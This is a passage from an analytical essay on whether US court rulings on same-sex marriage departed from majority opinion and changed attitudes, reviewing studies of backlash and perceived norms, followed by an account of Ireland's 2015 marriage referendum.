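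The law that the Iowa judges struck down also differed from what most residents wanted. Iowa gave same-sex couples neither marriage nor civil unions, but 58 percent of residents in a University of Iowa poll wanted one or the other. In *Redlawsk on Big Ten Gay Marriage Poll* (2008), David Redlawsk, a political scientist who worked on the poll, called this "the key" to the results.

Kastellec's model can be used to compare the two departures. On a scale of legal recognition, let no recognition be 0, civil unions 5 and marriage 10. The median voter is the person in the middle when people are ranked by how much recognition they prefer. A ruling brings the law closer to the median voter's preference, *m*, if it moves the law up from its old position, *q*, to somewhere below 2*m* − *q*. In Iowa *q* was 0, and the poll puts the median voter at civil unions, so *m* was 5 and the limit was 10. By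 this measure the old law and same-sex marriage were equally far from what the median voter wanted, and Vermont's remedy would have matched it exactly. But placing civil unions halfway is an assumption, and someone who thinks the name of marriage matters most would put them closer to 0.

Judges generally did not follow local opinion very closely. In *Court Decisions and Trends in Support for Same-Sex Marriage*, Egan and Persily (2009) found that in 1996, before the rulings they studied, support was in the low thirties in states whose courts later ruled on the issue, compared with 24 percent elsewhere. But support was no higher in states where couples later won than in states where they lost. Public opinion helps explain where lawyers brought cases and got them to a high court, but not how the judges ruled.

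Elected officials and voters acted in line with majority opinion more consistently than courts did. In all eleven states that Kastellec counts as having legalised same-sex marriage by legislation or popular vote, estimated support was well above half at the time. Vermont's court ruled in 1999 without majority support, while the legislature did not legalise same-sex marriage until 2009, when 59 percent were in favour.

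### A national majority and thirteen states without one

The ruling in *Obergefell* matched the opinion of most Americans. On that basis, The Week's *The democratic triumph of gay marriage* argues that opponents had lost democratically. But each state had its own marriage law, and most people in a state can disagree with a national majority.

Federal courts ended the bans in 34 states between 2010 and 2015. Kastellec estimates that when the courts acted, 21 of these states had majorities for same-sex marriage and 13 did not. The majority was clearly in favour in 14 states and clearly against in 9, but opinion in the other 11 was too close to half to be sure. Support was rising everywhere, so by the time of *Obergefell* the number of states without a majority was probably 13 or slightly fewer. In 2015 estimated support ranged from 35 percent in Mississippi to 77 percent in Massachusetts.

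Kastellec credits *Obergefell* with reversing policy in only seven states: Georgia, Kentucky, Louisiana, Michigan, North Dakota, Ohio and Tennessee. Lower federal courts had already ruled against most of the bans, though some of those rulings were on hold. *Obergefell* was not a counter-majoritarian ruling, because the Supreme Court's jurisdiction is the whole country and a national majority supported same-sex marriage. A federal judge's ruling against the ban in a state like Mississippi was counter-majoritarian, because most people in the state opposed same-sex marriage.

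Polls cannot show whether the state or the national majority is the right one to count. Roberts and Scalia would say the state majority, since the states had always defined marriage. Someone who sees marriage as a national constitutional right has more reason to count the whole country.

People may also care about the law in states where they do not live. Many opponents thought same-sex marriage anywhere would change what marriage meant everywhere, and many supporters wanted couples in other states to have the same rights. Kastellec simulated a national ruling in each year from 1993 to 2015 and found that it would have displeased more people than it pleased until 2011, the first year in which he estimates that a national majority supported same-sex marriage. If people cared about other states, an early ruling would have been much more unpopular and a late one more popular. But he had to assume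 how strongly each side cared, and if opponents cared much more than supporters, the turning point would have come later.

### When the law lagged behind the public

In 21 states, federal judges gave the majority what it wanted. Support for same-sex marriage was barely above half in Georgia and Missouri, but Colorado, Nevada and Oregon had bans despite large majorities in favor of it. Those bans were in the state constitutions, so legislators could not repeal them with an ordinary vote. An essay on SCOTUSblog connects this to the legal scholar John Hart Ely's argument that judges have the strongest democratic case for stepping in when something blocks the normal ways of changing the law. That argument fits Colorado much better than Mississippi, where most people still supported the ban.

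State laws on gay rights often departed from majority opinion. In *Gay Rights in the States*, Lax and Phillips (2009) used multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) to estimate support for eight policies in every state from 41 national polls conducted between 1999 and 2008. They compared these estimates with state law in June 2009, or in 2003 for laws against gay sex. The law matched majority opinion in 62 percent of the state-policy combinations.

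| Policy | Average support across states, percent | States with a majority in favour | States where law matched the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on housing discrimination | 75 | 50 | 20 |
| Hate crimes law covering sexual orientation | 70 | 50 | 31 |
| Ban on job discrimination | 62 | 48 | 22 |
| Health benefits for state employees' partners | 59 | 48 | 16 |
| Civil unions | 49 | 25 | 37 |
| Legal gay sex | 45 | 19 | 32 |
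| Adoption by a second parent | 43 | 10 | 43 |
| Same-sex marriage | 39 | 6 | 46 |

Majorities favoured the gay rights policy in 256 of the 400 combinations of state and policy, but the state lacked the policy in about half of those 256. Most mismatches between policy and majority opinion were of this kind. The main exception was gay sex, which many states had legalised before a majority approved of it, often because of lawsuits.

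Law matched majority opinion more closely on same-sex marriage than on any other policy compared, mainly because most people opposed it and the law generally did not allow it. Iowa and Maine had legalized it without majority support, while New York and Rhode Island had not legalized it despite majority support. Estimated support in Maine was 49 percent, and voters there repealed the new marriage law that November.

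Lax and Phillips think public attention explains much of the difference between policies. They counted 2,098 *New York Times* articles on same-sex marriage from 2000 to 2005, 53 on housing discrimination and 49 on health benefits. Legislators have more reason to do what voters want on an issue that voters are watching. They estimate that a well-publicised policy needed about 57 percent support for an even chance of becoming law, and an obscure one about 73 percent. Religious conservatives also had influence out of proportion to their numbers. These are correlations across states, and a newspaper count is a crude measure of attention. But the gap between opinion and law on housing and jobs is too large for polling error to explain.

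Krimmel, Lax and Phillips (2013), in *Gay Rights in Congress*, studied 23 votes between 1993 and 2010 and found that Congress was also slow to act on gay rights policies that most of the public supported. A court can therefore sometimes move the law towards the majority by striking down a statute that legislators have left alone. Job discrimination is the best example outside marriage. Majorities in 48 states wanted a ban on it by 2009, but Congress never passed one. Gay workers gained nationwide protection only in 2020, when the US Supreme Court ruled that an existing law against sex discrimination covered them.

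## Whether rulings changed what people thought

About one in four Iowans supported same-sex marriage when the state's supreme court ruled for it in 2009. By November 2013, nearly half did, according to a poll that Kreitzer and colleagues report. That rise is weak evidence that the ruling persuaded anyone, because support was also growing in states whose courts had not acted. To isolate a ruling's effect, researchers have interviewed people before and after a ruling, shown news of one to some people and not others, and compared places where the law changed with places where it did not.

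Flores and Barclay, in *Backlash, Consensus, Legitimacy, or Polarization*, consider four things that could happen after a ruling or a new law:

- Backlash: the public turns against the policy or the group it helps.
- Legitimacy: the change in the law makes both more acceptable.
- Polarization: supporters and opponents both become firmer, so the average may not move.
- Consensus: the law follows a change in attitudes and has no further effect on them.

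Klarman's theory is consistent with any of the four, since countermobilization can occur without anyone changing their mind. Barclay and Flores (2017), in *Policy Backlash*, object that scholars often conflate countermobilization with a change in opinion. They argue that new bans in other states may have spread the way policies normally spread between states, and so do not show that support fell in the state whose law had changed.

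### Looking for a backlash

Bishin, Hayes and colleagues tested for opinion backlash directly. Over twelve days they recruited 2,402 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and randomly assigned each person one invented news story. In one story a state court legalised same-sex marriage, in another a state legislature did, and a third described a gay pride parade. A comparison group read about gun control.

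Neither the court's decision nor the legislature's produced a backlash. The researchers also found none among evangelical Christians or people who strongly favour social hierarchy, the two groups that earlier work suggested were most likely to react badly.

An invented story can't fully reproduce the effect of a real defeat, so the researchers also compared opinion before and after 26 June 2013, when the US Supreme Court decided *Windsor* and ended the Proposition 8 case. Support for same-sex marriage, the strength of people's feelings about it and their warmth towards gay people hardly changed. This is good evidence against a sharp, immediate reaction. It is weaker evidence about the places where a reaction was most likely, because the 2013 rulings left most states' marriage laws unchanged. Opponents in Texas, for example, lost much less in 2013 than in 2015, when the Court legalized same-sex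 marriage nationwide.

Bishin and colleagues conclude that fear of a backlash is no reason to delay a ruling. Their results support this conclusion only for public opinion, not for political harms such as a Vermont legislator losing a seat or an Ohio couple seeing their state adopt a ban. In a later paper, *Elite Mobilization* (2020), the same researchers attribute the political reaction to leaders and organised groups who already opposed gay rights, and argue that journalists and scholars mistook it for a change in public opinion. Most of this explanation is compatible with Klarman's argument.

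### Iowa in 2009 and the states that changed in 2013

Kreitzer, Hamilton and Tolbert (2014), in *Does Policy Adoption Change Opinions on Minority Rights?*, used a telephone survey of a random sample of Iowans, who were interviewed in the days just before *Varnum* and again just after. Most of them had not wanted the ruling. No couple had yet married under it, so any change in opinion had to come from the announcement rather than from experience of the law.

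Some Iowans moved towards the court's position. Support rose by 4.4 percent among those aged 18 to 25, by 3.4 percent among people who were not evangelicals and by 6.5 percent among those with gay friends or relatives, after the researchers allowed for other differences. The people who switched mostly resembled existing supporters, being younger, better educated, less religious or more Democratic than other Iowans. Kreitzer and colleagues suggest that the ruling put social pressure on them to conform, or prompted people who were already close to switching. They sensibly refer to "expressed attitudes", since someone under social pressure may give an interviewer a different answer without changing their mind.

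The second interview also asked whether Iowa should amend its constitution to overturn the ruling. Among people who disagreed with the judges, those who had more education, had gay friends or relatives, or were not evangelicals were far more likely to accept the decision. For a court, such acceptance may be more useful than persuasion.

The changes were small, however, and a few percent of one age group in a telephone survey of one state may be only a handful of people. The study also had no comparison group outside Iowa, so other news that week could have changed people's views. Its results fit the legitimacy model for part of the public and provide little evidence about the rest.

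Flores and Barclay used panel data on attitudes to same-sex marriage and feelings towards gay men and lesbians to compare states that gained same-sex marriage around the time of the 2013 rulings with states that did not. Anti-gay attitudes fell most where the law had changed. According to the Williams Institute's summary, *The Effect of Same-Sex Marriage Policy on Mass Attitudes* (2016), the study found no large or lasting negative reaction among the general public.

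Because the study followed the same people over time, newcomers to a state cannot explain the result. But states do not adopt same-sex marriage at random, and opinion in those that did so in 2013 may already have been changing faster. The result is also better evidence about legalisation than about court rulings, because California regained same-sex marriage through a federal judgment that year, while Minnesota and Rhode Island enacted it by statute.

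### What people thought other people believed

Perceived norms are beliefs about what most other people think. They can change without any change in a person's own view, and they matter because people often go along with what they think is the common opinion. In *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, Tankard and Paluck (2017) measured both perceived norms and personal views around the time of the *Obergefell* ruling.

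The researchers began with an experiment before the Supreme Court's decision, with more than 1,600 participants, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. Some participants read that the Court was very likely to rule for same-sex marriage, and others that it was very unlikely to. The Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms* reports that these forecasts came from a fake panel of experts. Participants led to expect a favourable ruling thought that more Americans supported same-sex marriage and were more supportive themselves.

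The second study followed 1,063 people through five surveys between March and late July 2015. After the real ruling, they saw other Americans as more supportive of same-sex marriage than they had before, but their own views did not change. Tankard and Paluck found the same pattern in separate data that compared different people before and after the ruling. The pattern appeared among both liberals and conservatives.

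The experiment and the five-wave study therefore produced different results on personal views. The five-wave study deserves more weight because it measured responses to an actual ruling over several weeks, whereas participants in the experiment answered questions straight after reading a forecast. Tankard attributes the stability of personal views to other commitments, such as religion, and argues that people have less to base their guesses about public opinion on.

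The size of the shift in the perceived norm is less clear. Paluck's research group writes in *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?* (Behavioral Scientist) that perceived support rose twice as much as personal support had over the previous fifteen years. This cannot be a comparison in percentage points, because personal support rose by 25 points in Gallup's polls between 1999 and 2015, and perceived support did not jump by 50 points in a few days.

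The same group later found a reason to doubt that people had inferred public opinion from the ruling itself. In May 2022, while the researchers were tracking 3,000 people's views on abortion, someone leaked a draft of the decision overturning the Court's abortion precedents. Personal views again did not change. Perceived public support for legal abortion rose, even though the draft went the other way, by about half as much as the perceived norm on same-sex marriage had shifted after *Obergefell*. The most likely explanation is that people judged public opinion from the protests. In June 2015 they may likewise have judged it from the rainbow lights on the White House and photographs of weddings.

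If so, the effect of a ruling on perceived norms depends on whether supporters or opponents are more visible afterwards. Nobody studied the earlier cases in this way. *Goodridge* led to pictures of weddings in Massachusetts, but it was also followed by thirteen popular votes in a single year that showed, state by state, how many people were opposed. Those results could have made same-sex marriage seem less accepted.

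### States where the change came from outside

The least comforting results for supporters of *Obergefell* come from comparisons between states. The psychologists Eugene Ofosu and Eric Hehman and their colleagues used about a million responses, collected over twelve years, to Project Implicit, a website where visitors take tests of bias. The implicit tests infer bias from how quickly people sort words and pictures, while the explicit measures ask people directly how they feel. The researchers grouped the responses by state and compared the trend in bias before and after each state allowed same-sex marriage.

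Anti-gay bias was already stable or falling before states legalised same-sex marriage, and it fell about twice as fast afterwards, according to *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S* in the McGill Reporter, the news service of Hehman's university. In the fifteen states that had not legalised same-sex marriage by June 2015, bias rose right after *Obergefell*. Hehman suggests that support in those states was not yet high enough for most people to accept the federal ruling. He also thinks law and attitudes may drive each other, so the faster fall may be partly a cause of legalisation rather than a result of it.

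With a million responses, the averages are precise, but the respondents chose to visit the website and may not be typical of the public. A court ruling in the news could also change who visits. The researchers partly addressed this problem by checking their results against 10,870 respondents to a national election survey (the figure is from Inverse). The fifteen states also differed from the rest in religion, party and region, and other events there after June 2015 could have contributed to the rise.

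Calling this a contrast between local and imposed change is also misleading. That description counts 35 states as having changed locally, but Kastellec's figures show that federal courts ended the bans in 34 states in total. If fifteen of those were the states that waited for *Obergefell*, about nineteen of the "local" states also got same-sex marriage through a federal ruling. The rulings in Utah and Oklahoma, for example, hardly reflected local opinion. The fifteen differ from the other states in that they changed last and many of them had the least supportive publics.

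Adams-Cohen (2020), in *Policy Change and Public Opinion*, found a similar contrast on Twitter. He collected 4.4 million messages about same-sex marriage between 27 May and 31 July 2015 and linked 962,422 to a state. A computer program classed each as positive or negative, and its labels matched those of human readers on 83 percent of a test set. He then compared the thirteen states where, by his count, *Obergefell* changed the law with the rest.

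The thesis version, *New Perspectives in Political Communication*, reports a small difference. After the ruling, the share of positive messages rose by 3.8 percentage points in the other states and by 3.0 points in the thirteen, which is a smaller gain rather than a backlash. But nearly a third of all the messages date from the day of the decision, many from people who posted at no other time. Excluding that day, the positive share rose by 0.2 points in the other states and fell by 1.2 points in the thirteen.

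Twitter users were younger, richer and more liberal than other Americans, and a count of messages gives most weight to people who post often. The program also learned to classify messages as positive or negative partly from party labels. It counted a hashtag that Democrats used to find one another as a sign of a positive message, and a similar conservative hashtag as a sign of a negative one. Some of what it recorded may therefore have been conservatives joining the conversation, which is closer to mobilization than to a change of opinion. The difference between the two sets of states narrowed in mid-July and widened again before the data ended, so the study does not show whether it lasted.

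A ruling may also affect opinion in countries where it has no legal force. The European Social Survey was interviewing Israelis when the Court decided *Obergefell*, and Turnbull-Dugarte (2020), in *Homonegative attitudes after Obergefell v. Hodges*, compared the 218 people interviewed in the thirty days before the ruling with the 429 interviewed in the thirty days after it. The two groups were alike in age, education and other measured traits. The estimated share who agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish was 68 percent before the ruling and 61 percent after it.

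Chance alone would produce a gap that large about eight times in a hundred, so the overall result is only suggestive. Agreement fell only among women. Among men it rose from 59 to 66 percent, though that could easily be chance. Turnbull-Dugarte had expected women to react more strongly because they tend to be more religious in societies like Israel's, and he interprets the result as alarm at a change that might spread. One small survey is weak evidence for that argument, and its question was not about marriage.

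### Recognition laws in Europe

European evidence is useful because parliaments rather than courts made most of the changes. Aksoy, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Do Laws Shape Attitudes?*, studied more than 325,000 people in 32 countries from 2002 to 2016, using the same survey question as the Israeli study. They counted both same-sex marriage and registered partnerships as legal recognition.

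The researchers' estimates show that simple comparisons exaggerate the effect of a law, because tolerant countries were the ones that passed such laws. People in countries with legal recognition were 40 percentage points more likely to agree that gay people should be free to live as they wish. The gap fell to 9.8 points after the researchers accounted for religion, education, national income, other gay rights laws and similar differences. It fell to 3.5 points when they also accounted for each country's fixed characteristics and the steady trend it was already on.

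The remaining 3.5 points equal about a third of the rise in tolerance across Europe during the period. Recognition had little or no effect on attitudes towards immigrants, which suggests that the researchers were not just measuring a general liberal mood. In countries with less gender equality, attitudes improved most among religious, rural and less educated people, the opposite of what a backlash theory predicts.

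However, the estimate holds only if the model includes the trends, and some tests suggest that attitudes in the countries concerned were already moving differently before the law changed. The improvement appeared within two years and then seemed to fade. Aksoy and colleagues acknowledge that they have not conclusively proved cause. The study is fairly good evidence that recognition laws did not turn Europeans against gay people, but weaker evidence that the laws lastingly improved attitudes.

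### How the results fit together

The studies look contradictory mainly because they measured different things after different kinds of legal change.

| Study | Legal change | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitzer and colleagues | State court ruling, 2009 | Stated view of same-sex marriage | Rose in some groups |
| Bishin and colleagues | US Supreme Court rulings, 2013 | Stated view, its strength, warmth towards gay people | No real change |
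| Flores and Barclay | Legalisation in some states, 2013 | Stated view, feelings towards gay men and lesbians | Anti-gay attitudes fell most where the law changed |
| Tankard and Paluck | *Obergefell* | Own view and perceived norm | Own view steady; perceived norm rose |
| Ofosu and colleagues | Legalisation by state, then *Obergefell* | Implicit and explicit bias | Fell faster, but rose in the last fifteen states |
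| Adams-Cohen | *Obergefell* | Tone of Twitter messages | Relatively more negative in thirteen states |
| Aksoy and colleagues | European recognition laws | Tolerance of gay people | Rose by 3.5 points |
| Turnbull-Dugarte | *Obergefell*, seen from Israel | Tolerance of gay people | Probably fell |

The findings of Tankard and Paluck, Ofosu and colleagues, and Adams-Cohen could all be true of the same person. A woman in Mississippi who opposed same-sex marriage in May 2015 might still oppose it in July, so a survey of personal views would record no change. After seeing the celebrations, she might think that most Americans disagree with her, so her perceived norm would have risen. She might also resent the decision, answer a question about gay people more coldly than she would have in the spring, and post an angry message.

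A national survey of a thousand people includes few from the fifteen states and could miss a rise in hostility there, while studies of those states cover only a minority of the country. The American results are compatible with a ruling that left most people's own views unchanged, made support look more common everywhere, and irritated some people where local opinion was against it.

These studies are less helpful on whether it matters that a court made the change. Ofosu and colleagues found a faster decline in bias, but their result averages over statutes, popular votes, and state and federal court rulings. European parliaments seem to have had a mildly good effect, but perhaps the Iowa Supreme Court did too. To isolate the court's effect, researchers would need to compare states with similar publics, where courts acted against the majority in some and legislatures did in others. Kastellec's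 estimates showed that legislatures almost never did, and the nearest exception, Maine's 2009 law, never took effect.

The rise in bias in the last fifteen states could therefore be a reaction to judges, to the federal government or to same-sex marriage itself. The experiment by Bishin and colleagues is the cleanest comparison because they randomly assigned people to read about either a court or a legislature. Neither story provoked hostility, which counts against the idea that courts are uniquely likely to provoke a backlash in public opinion. The result also fits Klarman's concession in his 2012 book that legislatures would have met much the same resistance if they had acted as early.

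### What else moved opinion

Even the estimates that show rulings increasing support leave most of its long rise unexplained. Agreement with same-sex marriage in the General Social Survey climbed fairly steadily for more than a decade, with no obvious jump at any one ruling.

Lee and Mutz (2018), in *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, looked for other causes by following 1,378 American adults from November 2008 to October 2014 and again in February 2016. Respondents could favour marriage, civil unions only, or neither. Between one survey and the next, 16 to 29 percent changed their answer, mostly towards more recognition. The researchers compared people only with themselves at an earlier date, so fixed traits such as upbringing could not produce the results.

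Contact with gay people had the largest effect. The share of the panel who knew they had a gay friend or relative rose from 64 to 71 percent, and gaining one raised a person's chance of supporting same-sex marriage by more than 20 percentage points. Declining religious commitment also increased support. The estimated chance of support would rise from 19 to 53 percent for someone who went from attending services more than once a week to never attending, although few people changed that much. About a tenth of the panel gained education, and they also became more supportive.

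Opinion could instead affect contact and religion, since gay people may come out to friends who have already become more accepting, and churchgoers may leave a church whose teaching on homosexuality they have come to dislike. Lee and Mutz tested for this with a second statistical model and still found that contact and religion affected opinion. However, their measure of contact was crude and did not distinguish close relatives from distant acquaintances.

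Together these changes account for about 4 of the 13 points by which support for same-sex marriage rose in the panel, or about 30 percent of the increase. Age, sex, race, education, region and income did not predict whose views would change. Republicans moved more than Democrats, who had started out more favourable.

Lee and Mutz found no support for several popular explanations. Democrats and Black Americans did not shift more than others after President Obama endorsed same-sex marriage, and Catholics did not shift more after Pope Francis took a milder tone. People in states that had recently legalised same-sex marriage did not come to support it faster either. This conflicts with Flores and Barclay, but the clearest change they report was in attitudes towards gay people, whereas Lee and Mutz asked about marriage policy. The six years between the panel's first two interviews could also have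 hidden a short-lived effect like the one that may have occurred in Europe.

The panel's method also excludes whatever affected the whole country between two interviews. If *Windsor* had raised support equally in every state, the increase would fall in the unexplained part, along with the effects of television and other national influences. Rulings may also have changed opinion by increasing people's contact with openly gay couples. More of the panel openly identified as gay or lesbian by 2016, and a couple who can marry have a reason to tell neighbours and colleagues about their relationship. Drabble and colleagues found sixteen studies on how same-sex marriage affected society's attitudes or later policy. They report a generally positive link with public support for gay people's rights, but it is also unclear in those studies which caused which.

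### The Republican decline since 2022

The slow causes that Lee and Mutz identified cannot easily explain why Republican support for same-sex marriage in Gallup's polls fell by 18 points between 2022 and 2026. People who have gay relatives or degrees usually still have them a few years later, and a religious revival large enough to explain the drop would probably have been noticed.

Politics fits the timing better, because in the early 2020s Republican politicians and conservative media gave much more attention to transgender rights and to what schools teach about sexuality. Florida's 2022 law restricting classroom teaching on sexual orientation and gender identity is the best-known result. Disapproval may have spread from those disputes to gay people in general. Gallup has also recorded a fall since 2022 in the share of Republicans who consider gay relations morally acceptable, which suggests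 that the change in opinion went beyond marriage law.

Republicans may also have followed their leaders on marriage itself. Justice Thomas invited a challenge to *Obergefell* in June 2022, and later that year most Republicans in Congress voted against the Respect for Marriage Act. But Lee and Mutz found no sign that Obama's endorsement had moved Democratic voters more than other people, so the influence of such cues is easy to overrate. And if the recent drop among independents is real, the influence of Republican leaders will not be enough to explain it.

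Part of the fall might not involve anyone changing their mind. Gallup interviews different people each year, and between 2022 and 2026 some supporters of same-sex marriage may have stopped calling themselves Republicans, while some opponents may have started. This probably cannot explain all 18 points, because party loyalty seldom changes that fast, but only a survey that reinterviews the same people could measure how much it explains. Some Republicans may also have voiced support because they thought nearly everyone else did, and stopped once opposition became respectable again among people they knew. The research on perceived norms makes this plausible but does not show that it happened.

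It is hard to attribute any of the decline in support after May 2022 to *Obergefell*. Nationally, support rose by eleven points in the seven years after the decision, and Republicans, who had the most reason to resent it, reached their highest recorded support during that time. If the decline was a delayed backlash, it is unclear why resentment stayed hidden while the ruling was new and surfaced when most people had grown used to it. Chief Justice Roberts warned that closing a debate closes minds, but that gives no reason to expect such a delay. The abortion ruling is a more likely trigger, because Gallup finished its May 2022 poll a month before it and recorded the whole decline afterward, but the timing is also consistent with everything else that happened after that spring.

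*Obergefell* does play a smaller part, because without the ruling there would be no campaign to overturn it. Researchers could test for a larger effect by checking whether Republican support has fallen further in states where *Obergefell* changed the law than in states whose legislatures or voters had already legalized same-sex marriage. A single Gallup poll includes too few Republicans for that comparison, but several years of polls combined might have enough.

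## Ireland's 2015 referendum and votes in other countries

People who think voters rather than judges should have opened marriage to same-sex couples usually cite Ireland. On 22 May 2015, five weeks before *Obergefell*, 62 percent of Irish voters approved same-sex marriage, making Ireland the first country to do so by national referendum. Ireland's route was rare. *Minority Rights and Democratic Consensus* (Doyle, 2020) counted 29 countries with same-sex marriage, of which 22 had adopted it by legislation, four by court decision and two by a combination of both.

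### Irish cases before the referendum

In 1977, two British statutes from 1861 and 1885 still made sex between men a crime in Ireland, with a maximum penalty of life imprisonment. David Norris, a lecturer in English at Trinity College Dublin, challenged them in court that year. Ireland's Supreme Court ruled against him in 1983 by three votes to two, partly on the grounds that Christian teaching had always condemned homosexuality and that homosexual conduct harmed marriage.

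Norris then complained to Strasbourg under the European Convention on Human Rights. The Irish government argued that the moral fibre of a democratic nation was a matter for its own institutions, and that nobody had recently prosecuted consenting adults for private acts. Nobody argued before the European Commission of Human Rights, which considered the case first, that many Irish people were hostile to private gay sex between adults. In the *Norris case* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights replied that prosecutors could start enforcing the laws again at any time, and that some people's shock at what others did in private could not justify criminal penalties. Norris won by eight votes to six, with the Irish judge among the dissenters, according to RTÉ's *Gay rights landmark judgement*. Parliament took almost five years to comply, repealing the offences in 1993.

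The first marriage case came a decade later. Katherine Zappone and Ann Louise Gilligan, a couple since 1981, married in Vancouver in September 2003. The Irish tax authority refused to treat them as married, citing the definitions of "husband" and "wife" in the Oxford English Dictionary, so they sued.

In *Zappone & Anor -v- Revenue Commissioners & Ors*, Dunne (2006) rejected Zappone and Gilligan's claim in the High Court. She held that marriage in the 1937 constitution had always meant a union of a man and a woman. The couple argued that a consensus was forming in favour of same-sex marriage, but she saw little sign of one, since only a few places allowed same-sex marriage and the Irish parliament had expressly excluded same-sex couples from marriage in 2004. She also thought the state could be cautious until more was known about children's welfare, though she accepted that there was no evidence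 of harm. Three years later, the Iowa Supreme Court gave public opinion no such weight. Zappone and Gilligan appealed, but the referendum was held before Ireland's Supreme Court heard their case.

The Irish parliament created civil partnerships in 2010, partly because of a treaty. In the Belfast Agreement of 1998, the peace settlement for Northern Ireland, the Irish government promised to protect human rights at least as well as they would be protected there. The United Kingdom created civil partnerships in 2004, including in Northern Ireland, and UK Human Rights Blog's *The consequences of Ireland’s Vote for Equality* (2015) argues that this obliged Ireland to act. Irish civil partners gained most of the rights that spouses had on tax, pensions, inheritance and immigration, but they could not adopt jointly.

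Irish activists split over the new status of civil partnership, much as American activists had split over marriage itself. Ryan (2015) reports in *Ireland's Marriage Referendum* that some welcomed it as a substantial advance and others thought it confirmed that they were second-class citizens. Doyle thinks the split was useful because those who held out for marriage kept it on the agenda, while news coverage of the first partnerships showed the public that society could cope with them.

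### Whether the constitution required a vote

Only voters can amend the Irish constitution, by a simple majority in a referendum on a proposal from parliament. Whether same-sex marriage needed an amendment was less clear, because Article 41 requires the state to guard marriage "with special care" but does not define it. After the Zappone ruling, the justice minister, Brian Lenihan, said he had sound legal advice that the constitution would have to change. Successive attorneys general agreed, and Irish governments do not introduce bills that their attorney general considers unconstitutional.

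Several legal academics thought this was wrong. Tobin (2015), in *Ireland may vote yes but it never needed a referendum*, argued that parliament could have passed an ordinary statute, and that the courts could have accepted it as updating the meaning of marriage. He blamed politicians for the referendum, since no party was keen to champion the cause. An Irish Times opinion article, *Constitution is not an obstacle to legalising gay marriage*, describes Lenihan's statement as a contestable claim that people came to accept because others kept repeating it.

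Doyle thinks the courts would have struck down such a statute. Article 41 reflects a traditional Catholic idea of the family and refers to a woman's "life within the home". In 2009 the Supreme Court refused to extend the article to families not based on marriage.

Tobin and Ryan both rely on Dunne's remark that change was ultimately for the legislature. But in her judgment, the remark follows a passage about the hardships of unmarried couples, so it is weak support for the claim that the legislature could redefine marriage. Her use of the 2004 statute as evidence of what marriage meant helps their argument more, because a later statute could then presumably be evidence that the meaning had changed.

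Without a Supreme Court ruling, nobody could be sure whether the Irish constitution required a referendum on same-sex marriage. Elkink, Farrell and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the 2015 Marriage Referendum in Ireland*, suggest that the government feared the political damage if it passed a marriage law without a referendum and the court struck it down, forcing a referendum anyway. That worry is understandable, but it means Irish couples may have waited for a vote that the constitution did not require.

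### The Constitutional Convention

The Labour Party promised same-sex marriage in its 2011 manifesto. Its larger coalition partner, Fine Gael, was lukewarm, so the two parties passed the issue and seven others to a new Constitutional Convention. The Convention had 66 citizens, 33 politicians and an independent chairman, Tom Arnold. A polling company chose the citizens at random from the electoral register, balancing them by sex, age, region, social class and occupation. The politicians included four from the Northern Ireland Assembly.

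The members spent the weekend of 13 and 14 April 2013 on same-sex marriage. They heard first from constitutional lawyers and a professor of family therapy, then from three groups in favour and three against. The groups against were the Catholic bishops, the Evangelical Alliance and the Knights of St Columbanus, a Catholic lay order. Elkink and colleagues report that the speakers also included grown-up children of same-sex couples and a gay man who opposed same-sex marriage. Between sessions, the members sat at small tables and discussed what they had heard.

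Members of the Convention on the Constitution voted 79 to 19 in favour of allowing same-sex marriage, with one expressing no opinion (Convention on the Constitution, 2013). They voted 78 to 17 for wording that would require parliament to legislate, rather than wording that would permit it to do so. They also voted 81 to 12 for new laws on the parentage and guardianship of children in these families.

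Members' views became more liberal on average as they deliberated, but that probably does not explain the whole gap between their 79 votes and the 62 percent in the referendum. A third of the members were politicians, and people willing to give up weekends to discuss the constitution may differ from other voters.

The Convention mainly influenced politicians. Enda Kenny, the Fine Gael prime minister, was socially conservative by instinct and had avoided taking a position. The coalition's programme did not promise a referendum, so he could have let the matter drop, but he endorsed the Convention's recommendation and became a leading Yes campaigner. Because all the parties had taken part in the Convention, none of them opposed the amendment in parliament. The Convention gave Kenny political cover, as Keck thinks lawsuits did for some American legislators.

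### The vote of 22 May 2015

The amendment allowed marriage between two persons "without distinction as to their sex". referendum.ie's *Referendum on the Thirty-fourth Amendment of the Constitution (Marriage Equality) Bill 2015* gives the official result:

| | Votes | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 1,201,607 | 62.07 of valid votes |
| Against | 734,300 | 37.93 of valid votes |
| Invalid | 13,818 | – |
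| Total turnout | 1,949,725 | 60.52 of the electorate |

Turnout was the highest for an Irish referendum in twenty years. The amendment won in 42 of 43 constituencies and lost only in Roscommon–South Leitrim, where 51.4 percent voted against. Polls shortly before the vote had put support at around 70 percent, excluding undecided voters. They overstated it, as polls had in California in 2008.

The No campaign also resembled California's. It mostly avoided attacking gay people and concentrated on children, with posters saying that children deserved a mother and a father. The couple pictured on one of these posters supported same-sex marriage. Parliament had tried to keep children out of the argument by passing a separate law on adoption and guardianship, but the law was not ready until April, after the campaign had begun.

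The same message probably helped to pass Proposition 8, but it failed in Ireland. One reason may be that Irish law bans political advertising on television and radio and requires broadcasters to treat both sides of a referendum equally, so the No campaign could not repeat its warnings every night as the California campaign had. It also started much further behind than the California campaign.

Yes campaigners relied heavily on conversation. They encouraged gay people and their relatives to talk to neighbours about their own lives, and students at Trinity College filmed themselves phoning their grandparents. Doyle calls the campaign "a mass coming-out" and suspects that these stories helped it more than the posters about equality did. The first same-sex marriages took place that November.

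### Who voted Yes, and why

Elkink and colleagues commissioned a telephone survey of 1,006 adults in the week after the vote. Of those surveyed, 87 percent said they had voted, and 71 percent of those said they had voted Yes. Both figures are higher than the official results, so some respondents misremembered or exaggerated. The survey is therefore better for comparing groups than for estimating how many people in each group supported the amendment.

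Support for the amendment fell steadily with age, but Reidy, Elkink and colleagues (2015) conclude in *Young people voted in droves for marriage equality in Ireland* that it would have passed without young voters. Working-class and middle-class voters were about equally supportive, though farmers were less likely than others to vote Yes. The gap between town and country was smaller than in earlier votes on moral questions.

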